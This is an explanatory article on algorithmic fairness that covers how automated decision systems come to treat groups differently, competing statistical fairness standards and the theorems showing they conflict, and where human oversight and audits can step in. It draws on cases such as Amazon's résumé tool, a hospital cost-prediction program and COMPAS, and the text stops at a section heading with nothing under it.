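# Fairness in automated decisions: how discrimination is measured and reduced, and when a person should decide

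## How automated decisions come to treat groups differently

In an automated decision, a computer system scores, ranks or describes a person, and the result determines or helps determine what that person receives. Banks use such systems to approve credit, employers to sort applicants, public agencies to check benefit claims, and hospitals to choose patients for extra care. Some systems follow rules that a programmer wrote. Many others use machine learning, in which a program finds statistical patterns in records of past cases and applies them to new people. The results can differ between men and women, or between Black and White patients, often without anyone intending it. The field of algorithmic fairness studies where such differences come from, how to measure them and how to reduce them.

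Work on fairness focuses on protected attributes, the characteristics on which law or ethics forbids discrimination. Stanford's course text *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* lists race, color, religion, sex, national origin, age and disability for the United States, and notes that the exact list depends on the statute.

### One loan, from data to decision

A bank that wants to predict which loan applicants will repay can start with records of earlier borrowers. Each record holds inputs, such as income and existing debts, and a label showing whether the borrower repaid. The bank has labels only for people it lent to, so its records reflect its earlier lending decisions. A learning program searches for the combination of inputs that best predicts the label. The resulting model turns a new applicant's details into a score. In the simplest case, the score is an estimated chance of repayment,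 so about 75 out of 100 applicants with a score of 0.75 are expected to repay.

To turn a score into a decision, someone has to set a threshold, the cut-off above which the bank approves a loan. *Classification*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, explains that the right threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose the bank earns $1,000 on a repaid loan and loses $4,000 on a default. An applicant whose chance of repaying is p brings an expected profit of 1,000p − 4,000(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 0.8, so the bank approves applicants above 0.8. Software then sends out the refusals, or a loan officer reads the score and decides for herself.

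Even a score that is right on average produces errors. The bank refuses all 100 applicants who score 0.75, and 75 of them would have repaid. Each of those 75 is a false negative, a person wrongly predicted not to have the outcome. It approves all 100 who score 0.85, and 15 of them default. Each of the 15 is a false positive, a person wrongly predicted to have the outcome. (Many lenders predict default instead of repayment, which swaps the two terms and causes a good deal of confusion.)

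Groups can also differ in their base rate, the share of the group that has the outcome. If 90 percent of one group would repay a loan and 80 percent of another, a score that accurately predicts repayment will usually approve fewer people from the second group. Whether that is unfair depends on which of several numerical standards is used, and partly on why the rates differ. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) gives the example of employers who are less willing to hire disabled people. Someone without a job finds it harder to repay a loan, so a lender can pass on the employers' discrimination even when its predictions are accurate.

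Lawyers distinguish disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute, as when a bank subtracts points from every woman's score. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that looks neutral falls more heavily on one group without adequate justification. A bank that subtracts points for any gap in employment applies the same rule to everybody, but the rule has a disparate impact if more women than men have such gaps and the gaps do little to predict repayment.

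### How a difference gets in

"Biased data", the explanation people often give, is too vague to help anyone fix the problem. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) illustrates this with two imaginary engineers. One builds a smile detector that misses too many women's smiles, and she improves it by collecting more pictures of women. The other builds a model that predicts which job candidates are suitable, using ratings that human assessors gave to earlier candidates. It rates few women as suitable, and collecting more examples of women changes nothing. The problem is in the ratings. If the assessors undervalued women, adding more of their ratings teaches the model to do the same.

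Amazon's abandoned résumé tool is the best-known case of a system learning bias from a company's own records. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported for Reuters that a team had worked since 2014 on software that gave applicants one to five stars. The team built 500 models for particular jobs and places and trained them on résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015 the company saw that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The software marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It favored verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés.

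Amazon edited the models to ignore those terms, but could not be sure that they wouldn't sort candidates by sex in other ways, and it disbanded the team by early 2017. Dastin's account comes from five unnamed people. Some of them also said the tool recommended unqualified people almost at random, so bias was not the only reason to give up. Amazon replied that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

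A system can also go wrong with accurate records if its designers choose the wrong thing for it to predict. The standard example is a commercial program that American health systems used to pick patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues, 2019) compared the program's scores with patients' actual health at one hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. The researchers then simulated a selection without this gap by replacing healthier White patients above the automatic cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the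 patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

The program did not use race as an input. Its developers had trained it to predict the next year's medical costs, and it did so about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers that poorer patients face in reaching care, lower trust in the health system and the way doctors perceive Black patients. Whatever the causes, a program that predicts cost accurately will underrate the needs of Black patients. Ordinary quality checks are unlikely to catch this kind of error. According to *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, the model would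 have passed a conventional test of validity because cost was reliable and well measured.

The remedy was to change what the model predicted. The researchers trained new models that differed only in this respect. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7 percent when it predicted active chronic conditions. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the findings concern one algorithm at one medical center. This is true of the original sample, but the manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Training the model to predict a combination of health and cost reduced this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

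Policing has the same problem, because police forces have records of arrests rather than crimes, and they make more arrests where they patrol more. The error can also reinforce itself. Suresh and Guttag describe factory managers who watch one group of workers more closely than others and so find more mistakes in that group, which then seem to justify watching it even more closely.

A shortage of data can also lead to unequal treatment. A model has the least information about the people who appear least often in its training data. A representative sample does not fix this, because a group that makes up 5 percent of the population also makes up 5 percent of the sample. If the test data also includes few people from a group, the results can hide how badly the model performs for them. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial face-analysis software performed much worse on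 dark-skinned women. These women appeared in only 7.4 and 4.4 percent of the images in two common benchmarks, so a product could fail on them and still score well overall. Developers have since tested on more balanced collections, but equal numbers are not always enough. Levels of HbA1c, a blood measure that doctors use to diagnose diabetes, differ in complex ways across ethnic groups and between the sexes, so a single model for everyone may not work well for any group.

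A sound system can also cause harm through how it is used after development. Risk assessment tools in criminal justice estimate how likely a person is to commit a future crime. Courts have also used them "off-label", in Suresh and Guttag's phrase, to help determine the length of a sentence, which is a different question. For instance, younger defendants reoffend more often, yet judges tend to be more lenient with them because of their age. A judge who lengthens a sentence because of the score gives a young defendant extra prison time for being young, even if the prediction was accurate. *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harms from AI, describes a related shift, in which an organization adopts a system as an aid and later lets it run on its own.

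Language models, the programs behind chatbots, acquire group differences without their developers choosing a label such as repayment or cost. The models learn to predict the next word across huge collections of text, which pair some words with women and others with men. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) studied this in OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. It measured how much more strongly the words of a stereotyped sentence are associated in the model's training text than those of its anti-stereotyped counterpart, and compared this with how much the model prefers the stereotyped version. The correlation between the two measures rose sharply early in training and then held fairly steady. The model also improved on a general test of word prediction during that early period. The study's explanation is that the model picks up stereotypes through the same learning that makes it fluent. The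 timing fits this explanation, but a correlation cannot prove it. Later training, which turns the text predictor into an assistant, also introduces differences. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) found that these later stages affected stories about men and women unequally when the prompt stated the person's gender.

Models absorb both accurate and false patterns from their data. When a pattern is accurate, the dispute is about whether to reproduce it. Women ran 5 percent of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, for example, but Google chose to show a higher share of women in image results for "CEO". Other patterns are false. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) found that online media present women as younger than men across occupations, although US census data show no systematic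 age gap in the workforce. The researchers then had ChatGPT write about 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations under male and female names. It made the women 1.6 years younger on average, according to a summary by Nature Asia (2025), and less experienced, according to Stanford (2025). When asked to grade the résumés, ChatGPT rated older men more highly. The age gap in the résumés is small, but it does not reflect the workforce, and it would affect both steps if an employer used the same model to write and screen applications.

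### Why deleting the protected attribute is not enough

Removing the protected attribute from the inputs, which researchers call "fairness through unawareness", usually works poorly because other permitted inputs, known as proxies, carry the same information. Home address is the classic example, since where people live often indicates their race well. (Many authors also call cost a "proxy" for medical need, which is a different use of the word.)

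Many proxies that are each only weakly related to group membership can together predict it accurately. *Classification* gives the example of visits to the website Pinterest, which had a slight correlation with being female in the United States. A single signal like this barely helps predict a person's gender, but combining many can help a lot. Suppose there are two groups of equal size and a set of independent measurements, each following a bell curve whose average differs between the groups by a fifth of a standard deviation. The best possible guess of a person's group from n such measurements is right with probability Φ(0.1√n), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is 54 percent for one measurement, 84 percent for a hundred, and 98 percent for four hundred. Real inputs carry overlapping information, so accuracy climbs more slowly than this, but a browsing history or a long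 document contains a great many signals.

If gender helped a model predict the label, then after gender is removed from the inputs, the learning program can combine other inputs that jointly encode it and produce nearly the same model, with nearly the same accuracy. This is why Amazon's engineers could not be sure of their repairs. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* cites evidence that employers may also infer gender from other signals in a résumé, of which the wording is the richest. Language models can do this too. *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health* (2026) gave nine models records about people's circumstances that did not mention gender and had them guess it. In their guesses, "student" went with "female" at odds ratios above 5.84, where 1 would mean no association, and "retired" went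 with "male" at ratios from 1.31 to 2.95.

Deleting a protected trait and all its proxies can soon leave a model with little to predict from. A parole model could drop race and keep the number of previous offenses, but that number can reflect racial bias in policing. Kusner and Loftus describe this as a choice between removing all the data and keeping biased data. In medicine, removing race can cause harm when race correlates with causes that affect which drug is right for a patient. Deleting inputs also doesn't fix a bad label, which is why the health-care program was biased even though it excluded race from the start.

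### Where people can step in

A person can intervene in such a system during its design, in each case as it comes up, when monitoring its overall results, and on appeal. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that adding a human to the process is unlikely in itself to prevent wrongful outcomes.

Design choices have the widest effect, because the label, data, inputs and threshold affect every later decision. The 84 percent cut in the health-care case came from changing one of these. But the people consulted need the power to make changes. When the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardize grades in 2020, about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and disadvantaged students suffered disproportionately. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but EDPS notes that the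 group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

In case-by-case review, a person looks at the output beside the file and can approve, change or reverse it. This works well for cases that a model handles badly, such as a benefit claim with contradictory income records. It does little to reduce differences between groups, because they do not show in a single file. When doctors reviewed the health-care program's suggestions, 19.2 percent of the patients who enrolled were Black. Choosing patients at random within each band of scores would have made it 18.3 percent, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two figures. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within the same bands would have made it 26.9 percent.

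People can see differences between groups by comparing selections and errors across thousands of decisions, and can then move the threshold, order a new model or switch the system off. This monitoring requires data on group membership, which would be deleted under unawareness. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the gap because the hospital had recorded patients' self-reported race.

In an appeal, the person affected disputes a decision after it is made and brings facts that the system lacked. A successful appeal corrects that one outcome but does not change the model unless someone reports the finding to the designers. People also need to know that there is something to dispute. Critics of hiring software, including a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, acknowledged to Dastin in 2018 that suing an employer over it could be extremely difficult because candidates might never learn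 that the employer had used it.

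## What it means for a decision system to be fair

An auditor who finds that a bank approves fewer women than men still needs a standard to decide whether the gap is unfair. Researchers have proposed dozens. Most compare how groups are treated, but some of these consider all applicants, others only those who would have repaid, and others only those the bank approved. A few standards compare individual people. A system that meets one standard will often fail another, and better engineering cannot always prevent this. The problem is older than machine learning. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) traces it to the 1960s and 1970s, when specialists in school and job testing proposed rival definitions of fairness and found that a test could not meet all of them at once.

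### Standards that compare groups

Some notation makes the standards easier to distinguish. Let G be an applicant's group, A or B. Let Y be the outcome, 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. Let D be the decision, 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and let S be the score. Then P(D = 1 | G = A) is the probability of approval given that the applicant belongs to group A.

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates:

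P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

The impact ratio turns this into a single number by dividing one group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. The four-fifths rule flags ratios below 0.8. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, a study of gender gaps at Denmark's largest job portal, Kaya and Bogers (2026) caution that this threshold is only a rule of thumb from US practice and may not apply in Europe.

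Demographic parity is easy to check because it does not depend on who would have repaid, but this is also its weakness. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, point out that a bank could approve qualified applicants from group A and unqualified ones from group B, and still pass as long as the two groups' approval rates matched. This can happen without ill will if the bank has little data on group B. They also object that demographic parity can rule out perfect decisions. A bank that knew exactly who would repay, and lent only to those people, would fail the test whenever base rates differed between the groups.

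Conditional demographic parity compares only people with the same relevant qualifications, Q:

P(D = 1 | Q = q, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Q = q, G = B) for every q

A recruiter would compare women who have a nursing degree and ten years' experience with men who have the same. The result depends heavily on what counts as a qualification. If an employer counts an unbroken work history as a qualification, the comparison will miss any disadvantage that career breaks cause.

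Hardt and his co-authors proposed equalized odds, which takes the actual outcome into account:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B) for y = 1 and y = 0

With y = 1, this requires equal true positive rates, so applicants who would repay have the same chance of a loan in both groups. With y = 0, it requires equal false positive rates, so applicants who would default also have the same chance of getting one in both groups. Equal opportunity is a weaker version that keeps only the condition for y = 1. A system that made perfect decisions would meet both standards. But checking either standard requires the true outcomes, and a bank doesn't know whether the people it refused would have repaid.

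Calibration works in the opposite direction, from the prediction to the outcome:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) = s for every score s

Of the applicants who score 0.75, 75 percent should repay in each group. Equal predictive value, which many authors call predictive parity, applies the same idea to decisions. The share of approved people who repay should be the same in both groups:

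P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

A calibrated score does not ensure equal predictive value. Suppose the bank approves everyone above 0.8, and the approved applicants from group A mostly score about 0.95 while those from group B mostly score about 0.82. Even if the score is calibrated for both groups, about 95 percent of group A's borrowers will repay, compared with about 82 percent of group B's.

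### One set of loans, three standards

A system can meet one of these standards and fail another, as this invented example shows. Groups A and B each have 1,000 loan applicants. In group A, 600 would repay, and in group B, 400 would. In both groups, the bank's system approves 80 percent of the applicants who would repay and 20 percent of those who would not.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
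| Would repay | 600 | 400 |
| Would not repay | 400 | 600 |
| Approved and would repay | 480 | 320 |
| Approved and would not repay | 80 | 120 |
| Total approved | 560 | 440 |
| Share of approved people who repay | 85.7% | 72.7% |

The system satisfies equalized odds, since both groups have a true positive rate of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 20 percent. It fails demographic parity, because it approves 56 percent of group A and 44 percent of group B. The impact ratio is 440/560, or 0.79, just below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. The system also fails equal predictive value, with a gap of 13 percentage points between the groups.

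Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an identity that explains the conflict. Let p be a group's base rate, TPR and FPR its true and false positive rates, and PPV its predictive value. Of all the people in the group, the system correctly approves a share p × TPR and wrongly approves a share (1 − p) × FPR. The predictive value is the correct approvals divided by all approvals:

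PPV = p × TPR / [p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR]

The ratio of wrong to correct approvals is therefore

(1 − PPV)/PPV = (1 − p) × FPR / (p × TPR)

and solving for the false positive rate gives

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR, everything on the right is equal except p/(1 − p), so their false positive rates must differ whenever their base rates do. In the example, suppose the bank wants group B's predictive value to match group A's 85.7 percent while keeping the true positive rate at 80 percent. Group B's false positive rate would have to be (0.4/0.6) × (0.143/0.857) × 0.8, or 8.9 percent, against 20 percent in group A. The bank would approve about 53 people from group B who would default, where it now approves 120. To do this, it would need better predictions for group B, because raising the group's threshold alone would also turn away people who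 would repay. Total approvals in group B would then fall to 373 and the impact ratio to 0.67, so closing the gap in predictive value would widen the gap in approval rates.

Demographic parity also conflicts with the other two standards. To match group A, the bank would have to approve 560 people from group B, but only 400 people in that group would repay. At least 160 of the approved applicants would therefore default, so the predictive value would be at most 71.4 percent and the false positive rate at least 26.7 percent.

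### COMPAS and the impossibility theorem

This conflict became widely known through a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use in decisions about pretrial release, sentencing and parole. The tool, developed by Northpointe, scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Its questionnaire asks about prior arrests, crime among friends and family, employment, housing, substance use and personality, but not about race.

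In 2016 the news organization ProPublica compared COMPAS scores, which predict reoffending, with what defendants in Broward County, Florida, did later, and concluded that the tool was biased against Black people. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had labeled Black defendants high-risk (a false positive) nearly twice as often as White ones. Among those who did reoffend, it had labeled White defendants low-risk about twice as often as Black ones. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that the tool had equal predictive value, since defendants labeled high-risk reoffended at similar rates in both groups. Other researchers checked the individual scores and found them well calibrated.

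Chouldechova reanalyzed the records of 3,696 Black and 2,454 White defendants and found that both sides had described the tool correctly. It was roughly calibrated and had equal predictive value for both groups at the thresholds that mattered. Her regression results imply false positive rates of about 45 percent for Black defendants and 23 percent for White defendants. The base rates of reoffending were 51 and 39 percent, and her identity implies that with such a difference, a tool with equal predictive value must have unequal error rates. Lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for White defendants without changing the predictive value would have meant missing about 70 percent of the Black defendants who reoffended.

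Differences in criminal records did not fully explain the gap. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offenses and the seriousness of the charge. If a court added 12 months to every high-risk defendant's sentence, then among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would serve on average about two and a half months more than White defendants.

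All these comparisons rely on recorded reoffending. Chouldechova cites figures showing that US police solved only 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes, so some people recorded as not reoffending probably did. If police catch offenders from one group more often, the base rates and error rates are both wrong.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered calibration within each group and two balance conditions, which require that people who will have the outcome receive the same average score in each group, and that people who will not have it do too. A score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

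To prove this, let y be the average score of people who will have the outcome and x the average score of people who will not, and suppose both are the same in each group. In a calibrated system, a group's average score equals its base rate p, so p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, or x = (1 − y) × p/(1 − p). If p differs between the groups, the same x and y can satisfy the equation for both only when y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. The proof holds however the scores are produced, including when a judge estimates risks in her head.

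### How much room small gaps leave

The theorem concerns exact equality, which few practitioners demand. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) studied what is possible when an organization accepts differences of a few percentage points. They derived which combinations of error rates stay within a given tolerance and searched for models that achieve them on five real datasets. Many models came close to equality on false positives, false negatives and predictive value at once, even when base rates differed moderately. Finding such models was often easier when the organization had few places to fill.

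In the loan example, the gaps between the groups can be smaller when their base rates are closer. Suppose the base rates are 55 and 45 percent, the true positive rate is 80 percent in both groups, and the false positive rates are 22.5 and 17.5 percent. The predictive values are then 81.3 and 78.9 percent, so no gap in error rates or predictive values exceeds five points. With the original base rates of 60 and 40 percent, the same error rates leave a gap of nearly nine points in predictive value. Greater accuracy also narrows this gap. If the system approved only 5 percent of the people who would default in each group, the predictive values would be 96.0 and 91.4 percent even with the original base rates.

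Kleinberg and his colleagues had proved an approximate version of their theorem, which says that a system can nearly satisfy all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. This is consistent with Bell and colleagues' finding. The smaller the tolerance, the closer a case must be to one of those two exceptions, but a tolerance of five points can still allow a wide range of cases. Whether five points is acceptable depends on the decision. For a pretrial tool, it could mean that courts wrongly detain five more people out of every hundred in one group than in the other.

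Another approach is to calibrate the scores for each group and then make decisions with equal error rates, as in earlier work described in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026). Chouldechova's identity still holds for those decisions, so their predictive values will differ between groups. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that equal error rates and equal predictive values can coexist if people change their behavior in response to the rule. By Chouldechova's identity, imperfect predictions can achieve this only if the change in behavior makes the groups' base rates equal. A lending rule that encourages repayment might do that, but an auditor examining last year's decisions has to work with the base rates as they were.

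Matsui Smola and Smola are more pessimistic. They prove that if the data on two groups differ at all, a system can pass any finite list of tests that compare the groups' averages and still fail some further test. This holds even when base rates are equal, but the further test could be any mathematical function of the data, including one that nobody would consider relevant to fairness. The theorem is a good reason not to treat passing a list of tests as proof of fairness, but it does not show that every system is unfair in a way that matters.

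### Standards that compare individuals

Group averages can hide unfair treatment of particular people. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, mention a business that deliberately chooses the wrong members of a minority as customers, possibly to prove a point about the whole group. Its selection rates could look perfectly equal. They proposed individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. For any two people x and y,

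D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) measures how different the two people are in ways relevant to the decision, from 0 to 1. Mx and My are their chances of each possible decision, and D (no longer the bank's decision) is the distance between those chances. For a yes-or-no loan, D is the difference between their chances of approval. If two applicants are 0.05 apart, their chances of a loan may differ by at most five percentage points. An ordinary threshold breaks this rule because it refuses everyone at 0.79 and approves everyone at 0.81. To follow the rule, the system has to randomize decisions near the cut-off so that the chance of approval rises gradually.

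Defining d, the measure of similarity, is difficult. Someone has to judge how alike a nurse with irregular shifts and a salaried clerk are as borrowers, and a biased measure leads to biased decisions. Dwork and colleagues call the availability of such a measure one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. They wanted it to be public, open to revision, and either imposed by a regulator or proposed by a civil rights organization.

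Counterfactual fairness instead compares a person with an imagined version of the same person. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. For a member of group A with characteristics x, and for either decision d,

P(D(G←A) = d | X = x, G = A) = P(D(G←B) = d | X = x, G = A)

D(G←B) is the decision this person would have received in group B, counting everything else the change of group would have altered. Calculating it requires a causal model, which is a set of equations describing what influences what. An analyst uses the person's record to estimate background factors that the group does not affect, switches the group in the model, and recalculates the person's other characteristics and the decision.

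In their example, aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. People of a certain race also like red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. A car insurer that charges more for red cars will overcharge people of that race, even though it never uses race. In a simple linear model, adding race as an input corrects the error, because the insurer can then separate the preference for red that comes from aggression from the preference associated with race.

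Statistics on decisions and outcomes cannot always reveal such a difference. Hardt and colleagues proved that two situations can have identical statistics on group, outcome and decision but different causes that call for different judgments about fairness. Conclusions about counterfactual fairness are only as good as the causal model behind them, and experts can disagree about that model without any data to settle the disagreement.

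Kusner and colleagues also argue that their approach makes the conflict between equal opportunity and equal predictive value irrelevant. If the base rates differ because employers discriminated against one group, their approach is to predict only the part of repayment that does not depend on group membership. This removes the conflict by changing what the bank predicts, so the bank may approve people who are in fact less likely to repay.

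### Do unequal error rates show unfairness?

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Brian Hedden (2021) rejects the assumption that fairness requires all these equalities. He imagines people who each receive a random coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads. Each person is then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. A program uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. The program ignores which room each person is in, and nobody could predict better.

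Suppose each person in two rooms holds a coin labeled with its chance of landing heads, and a program predicts heads whenever the label is above 0.5. In room A, 12 people have coins labeled 0.75 and 8 have coins labeled 0.125. In room B, 10 have coins labeled 0.6 and 10 have coins labeled 0.4. If the coins land in the proportions on their labels, each room gets ten heads, so the base rates are equal. But the false positive rate is 30 percent in room A and 40 percent in room B, the false negative rates are 10 and 40 percent, and the predictive values are 75 and 60 percent. The program makes more mistakes in room B because the coins in that room are closer to even, which is not unfair to the people there. Of the eleven statistical standards that Hedden examined, only calibration within groups is not ruled out as a requirement of fairness.

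The example shows that unequal error rates do not by themselves prove unfairness, but it does not show what they indicate in a real case. Hedden accepts that they may be evidence of bias, and that race, unlike a room, affects people's lives and the records a program uses. His argument also mainly concerns predictions, and a court can use a fair prediction unfairly. In a reply summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, critics say that his argument does not apply to most current automated decision systems, and that some systems may still need to meet the standards he rejects.

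Even calibration, which Hedden keeps, gives only weak protection. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, describe a bank that wants to avoid lending to minority applicants, so it scores people only by neighborhood, ignoring income and credit history. If 70 percent of the applicants from one district would repay, everyone there scores 0.7. The score is calibrated as long as majority and minority applicants within the district repay at the same rate. But if the bank lends only to people who score at least 0.8, it will refuse every applicant from the district, including those whose own finances would have earned them 0.95. An auditor who checked only calibration would approve a version of redlining, the illegal practice of denying credit to whole neighborhoods.

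### Judging a policy by what it does

Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer to start with the consequences of a decision. In many cases they recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible, using protected attributes if they help, and applying the same threshold to everyone. Error rates will usually still differ between groups, because they are averages over everyone on each side of the threshold, including people far from it. A group with more high-risk people will therefore have different error rates even under the same threshold.

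In a 2023 expansion of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues illustrate this with diabetes screening, using survey data on about 15,000 US adults. Diabetes affects 11 percent of Asian Americans and 9 percent of White Americans. If doctors screen everyone whose risk is at least 1.5 percent, they test 81 percent of Asian Americans and 69 percent of White Americans, which violates demographic parity. To screen 75 percent of each group, doctors would have to raise the threshold to 2.2 percent for Asian patients and lower it to 1 percent for White patients. Both groups would be worse off, because some Asian patients would miss a test they needed and some White patients would have one that was not worth the trouble.

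Corbett-Davies and colleagues make a similar case against ignoring gender in COMPAS. Among Broward County defendants with a score of 7, about 65 percent of men and 55 percent of women reoffended. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5, so a judge who treats equal scores alike holds women to a stricter standard. They also criticize causal definitions of fairness. In their model of college admissions, a strict criterion related to counterfactual fairness requires the college to admit every applicant with the same probability, whatever their academic record.

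The diabetes case suits this approach because every patient wants an accurate decision and there are enough tests for everyone. With loans and university places, the people involved want different things, and Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that a single threshold may then be wrong. A lender might use different standards to improve the long-run distribution of wealth, or a college might do so because a diverse student body benefits everyone. To judge a policy by its consequences, someone has to decide how much each consequence is worth. The approach also depends on accurate risk estimates, and a biased label can make those wrong.

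### Matching the standard to the decision

Demographic parity makes most sense when the aim is to distribute opportunities proportionally, or when nobody trusts the recorded outcomes. Equalized odds would have been a poor test of Amazon's résumé tool, for example, because the answers treated as correct came from the company's own hiring history. Chouldechova considers demographic parity well suited to employment and admissions but hard to justify for predicting reoffending. Conditional demographic parity suits recruitment when employers and applicants can agree on what counts as a qualification.

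When a system provides help, the worst mistake is usually to overlook someone who needs it, so false negatives matter most. Bell and colleagues give the example of a school that offers tutoring to students at risk of failing ninth grade. Its administrators might want equal false negative rates and equal numbers of privileged and underprivileged students in the program. For detention and other penalties, the more serious harm is to people who would have done nothing wrong, which is a reason to compare false positive rates. The equal opportunity criterion suits a lender that wants creditworthy people in every group to have the same chance of getting a loan.

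Calibration matters whenever a person reads the score. If a score of 7 means different risks for men and women, a judge who knows this has a reason to treat men and women with the same score differently, and a judge who doesn't know will misjudge some of them. Equal predictive value is useful for investigations such as benefit fraud checks, where it shows whether suspicion is equally well founded in each group. Individual fairness needs an agreed measure of similarity, and counterfactual fairness needs a credible causal model, so both are easier to apply in a narrow field with well-understood causes than to job applicants in general.

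People can reasonably weigh these reasons differently when they choose a definition of fairness. Someone who favors demographic parity for loans believes that a group's lower repayment rate should not reduce its share of credit, perhaps because past discrimination caused the lower rate. Someone who favors equalized odds accepts repayment as the right basis for lending and wants both groups to face the same error rates. Someone who favors equal predictive value wants approval to predict repayment equally well for both groups. More data can show how large each policy's burdens are and who bears them, but it can't settle who should bear them. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) concludes that practitioners must make this choice explicitly for each setting.

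They can consult other people when making this choice. Kaya and Bogers settled on conditional demographic parity after interviewing job seekers, recruiters and company representatives. Legislators can also choose for everyone. A 2019 Idaho bill would have required pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates across groups, but it never became law.

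## Finding discrimination in the records of a working system

In an observational audit, the auditor looks for discrimination in the records of decisions a system has already made about real people. The auditor compares groups by one or more of the standards above and tries to explain any gap. A paired test, which submits matched applications, can isolate the effect of a name or a gender, but only real decisions show how many people a system turned away and who they were.

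### From records to a finding

The auditor starts by choosing one decision to study. Hiring software may reject half the applicants at a first screening and then rank the rest. An auditor who studies only the ranking will miss anyone the screening rejected unfairly.

The auditor also has to choose which groups to study and a population to compare them with, and these choices can change the result substantially. In 2025 officers in South Wales used smartphones to scan the faces of 271 people and search for them in police databases. According to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026), which relays police figures reported by the Guardian, 24 percent of these people were from ethnic minorities, who make up about 7 percent of the area's population. On those numbers, a resident from an ethnic minority was about four times as likely to be scanned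 as a White resident. But ethnic minorities make up 11 percent of the people arrested in the area, and the ratio falls to about 2.6 if arrests are the benchmark. The population includes many people officers had no reason to check, and the arrest figures depend on whom the police chose to stop. A better comparison would need records of similar encounters that ended without a scan.

Next, the auditor computes each group's selection rate and, if the records show true outcomes, its error rates. A gap may have an innocent explanation. Suppose a company filling two jobs uses software that advances 52 percent of men and 28 percent of women, an impact ratio of 0.54. For the engineering job, 800 men and 200 women applied, and the software advanced 60 percent of each. For the writing job, 200 men and 800 women applied, and it advanced 20 percent of each. Neither job has a gap, so the whole difference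 comes from which job men and women applied for. The auditor might still ask whether recruiters steered women toward the more competitive job. As with conditional demographic parity, adjusting for a factor that is itself biased, such as managers' ratings, would hide discrimination.

Finally, the auditor can test alternatives by rerunning the records with a different threshold, without a suspicious input, or with a new label, as the researchers did with the health-care program that predicted costs. If one of these changes narrows the gap with little loss of accuracy, the organization will struggle to argue that it needs the existing system.

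### How large a gap chance can produce

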